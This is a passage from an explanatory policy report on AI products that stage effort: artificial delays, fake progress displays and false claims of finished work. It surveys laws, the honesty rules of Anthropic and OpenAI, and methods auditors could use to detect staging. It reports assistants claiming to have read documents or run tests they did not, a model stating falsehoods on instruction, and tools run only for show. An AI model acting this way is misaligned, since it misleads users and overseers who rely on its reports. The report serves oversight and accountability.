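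The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. Online platforms are services that publish material on behalf of their users, such as social networks and marketplaces, so the ban would not normally cover a private conversation with a chatbot. It also excludes practices that the consumer directive already covers.

The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to strengthen consumer law against dark patterns and other online practices. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would still have to agree to any proposal, so the act creates no duties for companies yet.

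### American states and China

Several American states have passed laws about bots and about companion chatbots, which are designed to keep people company.

| Law | Took effect | Main duty relevant to staging |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | July 2019 | Do not hide that a bot is a bot in order to deceive people into a purchase or influence their vote |
| Utah's AI disclosure law | May 2024 | Tell consumers who ask that they are dealing with an AI |
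| Maine's chatbot law | September 2025 | Tell consumers if they might otherwise think a chatbot is human |
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | Tell users that the companion is not human, and remind them at least every three hours |
| California's companion law | January 2026 | Reveal the AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and remind known minors every three hours |

None of these duties covers whether a pause or a search is real. A companion could remind users every three hours that it is software and still wait ten seconds before each reply to seem to be thinking about them. Users of the emotionally supportive chatbot in *Watching AI Think* believed something very similar. States also have general laws against deceptive business practices, which are better suited to challenging false claims of work.

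China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. That December, its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. Providers would have to tell users that they are talking to an AI and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The draft would also prohibit using misleading information or "emotional traps" to push users into unreasonable decisions. That wording could cover faked effort and staged mistakes even when users know the system is an AI, at least where the pretense affects a decision.

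### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, which go further on honesty than most of these laws. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says the model should basically never lie or try to create a false impression, even through technically true statements or misleading emphasis. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec also says models should not mislead users through false statements or deliberate omissions.

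The two companies differ more on who can change the rule. In that version of the Model Spec, not lying was a default that explicit instructions could override, although OpenAI revises the document often and may have changed this. Anthropic lets an operator give Claude a different name and personality, but not use them to deceive users against their interests. The difference may be smaller in practice, since in Anthropic's own tests Mythos 5.1 more often followed instructions to state falsehoods when it judged the harm to be low.

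Anthropic sets a stricter standard than OpenAI for displayed reasoning. Claude's reasoning may be exploratory, but it should lead into the final answer and reflect what drives the model's behaviour. Under OpenAI's document, the reasoning trace is hidden and users see at most a summary. One reason is that hidden reasoning can be more useful to an overseer if nobody trains it to look good. This makes sense for the trace, but it leaves open how accurate the summary that users read has to be.

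Anthropic asks Claude to be honest about what it did and did not do, and not to pass off a deliberately weaker result as its best work. OpenAI asks its models to be forthright about their actions and confidence. A model that invents a test result breaks both companies' rules.

However, these documents cover the model's conduct, and a lot of staging happens elsewhere in the product. A web developer can add a timer that delays an honest model's answer, and nothing in the model's input will show it. A company that wanted its rules to cover the whole product would have to apply the same standard to its spinners, status messages and delays.

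These promises are also voluntary. A regulator might treat a company's public statement that its assistant always reports its work truthfully as a product claim, and act if the company knew it was false. It would be harder to act on a document that describes how a model should behave, because it sets a goal without guaranteeing that the model will meet it.

### How could an auditor catch it?

The FTC caught Restoro and Reimage partly by posing as a customer. Its investigators used a computer with antivirus software and no security or performance problems, according to SecurityWeek. When the companies' telemarketers reported problems anyway, the investigators knew the diagnosis was false.

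An auditor could test an AI system in the same way, by setting tasks where the honest answer is known. For example, they could ask an assistant to summarise a document behind a dead link, or to check a figure while its search tool is switched off. If the assistant reports that it read the document or confirmed the figure, the claim is false. OpenAI's broken-search test is similar, but an outside auditor could run this kind of test on the finished product, including any instructions the operator has added.

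Delays require a comparison between what the user sees and what the server did:

withheld time = time the text appears − time it was ready on the server − network delay.

For text that arrives gradually, the auditor would calculate this for both the first and the last word, to distinguish a long initial wait followed by normal streaming from a finished answer that the site types out slowly.

Without access to the server, an auditor can send the same prompts to a company's chatbot and to the same model through its developer interface, then compare response times. If the chatbot is 6.9 to 7.1 seconds slower on nearly all of 200 prompts, a timer is the likely cause, because delays from congestion would vary much more. But a company could make a fake wait look like congestion by varying its length randomly, much as Jones and Bergen's software randomized its typing delays to look human. Timing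 from the outside can therefore raise suspicion, but confirming it requires the server's records.

Interface code can give clearer evidence. Waddell found TurboTax's fixed animation by reading code that the website sent to every visitor. This method can't detect delays that run on the company's servers, and the code can differ from what users experience. On compar:IA, for example, a fault made stored answers appear much faster than the code was meant to show them. An auditor should therefore both read the code and time the product.

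Claims of completed work are the easiest to check against logs. The auditor would draw a random sample of messages such as "I ran the tests" and look for the matching action in each log. If all 300 claims in a sample have a match, probably fewer than 1% of such claims are false, because if 1% were false, the chance of finding none in 300 would be only about 5%. Even then, a product that makes a million such claims a day could be making almost 10,000 false ones.

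The logs have to be complete, and nobody should be able to edit them afterwards. Even then, an assistant can run a tool for show, so an auditor would want to know whether the tests it ran covered the code it changed and whether it reported the results correctly.

Records of A/B tests, in which a company gives different users different versions of a product, would show why the company kept a delay. If it tried waits of 0, 3 and 7 seconds and chose 7 because more people subscribed, the record would be evidence of both the company's purpose and the delay's effect on customers' decisions. If the record showed that users caught more mistakes after 7 seconds, it would support the company's defence. Some companies let software choose the best-performing version automatically, so nobody writes down a reason, but an auditor could still ask whether the software was set to maximise revenue, ratings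 or accuracy.

Companies might respond by keeping fewer records, so a regulator would have to require them to keep test results for a minimum period. Staff complaints are also worth requesting, since Office Depot's employees had described the problem four years before the television report.

An independent researcher can run test tasks, time the product and read the code in a browser, but cannot demand logs or A/B tests. The FTC can demand documents during an investigation. In the EU, national market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers of the AI Act, while the Commission's AI Office covers some systems, such as those whose provider also made the underlying model. Consumer authorities enforce the directive on unfair practices. Ropes & Gray point out that national authorities may interpret Article 50 differently. They could also disagree about whether a particular pause is misleading.

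### A ban, a disclosure duty or a test of materiality?

A ban on staging would be simple to state, and a regulator could enforce it without proving that a progress bar changed anyone's mind. But a ban on every display that doesn't match the work behind it would also cover a language tutor that makes deliberate mistakes for students to correct, and software that evens out the pace at which text appears. Exempting these would mean arguing about a display's purpose, which the ban was meant to avoid.

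Companies could also get around a ban on idle waiting by giving the system pointless work. For example, a model could write a thousand unnecessary words before each answer. Users would wait just as long for an answer that was no better, and the company would use more electricity.

A narrower ban could cover only false statements that a system has performed an action. Logs can usually show whether the action happened, and banning these statements would deprive users of nothing useful. The main objection is that even a careful company cannot prevent all of them. If each one led to a fine, companies might stop their systems from describing their work at all, and users would lose the true reports too. Limiting penalties to companies that ignore a known problem, or that instruct a model to make such statements, would reduce this risk.

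A disclosure duty would leave people free to choose staging they like. It works well for deliberate pauses, because a label such as "Your answer is ready. We're giving you 10 seconds to think first" is short and true. It cannot repair a false claim that the system checked something, and it works badly if the notice is general or appears elsewhere. The Commission warns that people stop noticing repeated banners, and in the *AI Watchdog* experiment, briefing people beforehand did not make them comply less with manipulative chatbots.

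A materiality test covers displays that affect people's decisions, so it would not restrict typing dots. American law already uses this test, and the EU's consumer directive is similar. The evidence it requires is hard to get, because most experiments on staged effort measured ratings rather than decisions, and companies that know whether a delay increases sales have little reason to publish the results. Cases also take a long time. Office Depot used its program for at least seven years, and the settlement came more than two years after it stopped. The test may also miss a delay that wastes a few seconds of everyone's time without changing what anyone buys.

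Regulators could make the test easier to apply by requiring companies to produce the evidence. A company that displays work its system is not doing would have to keep its test results and show, if asked, that the display does not mislead people into buying or relying on the product. This would be a burden for a small company that has never run such a test, but it could avoid this by tying its progress messages to actual progress.
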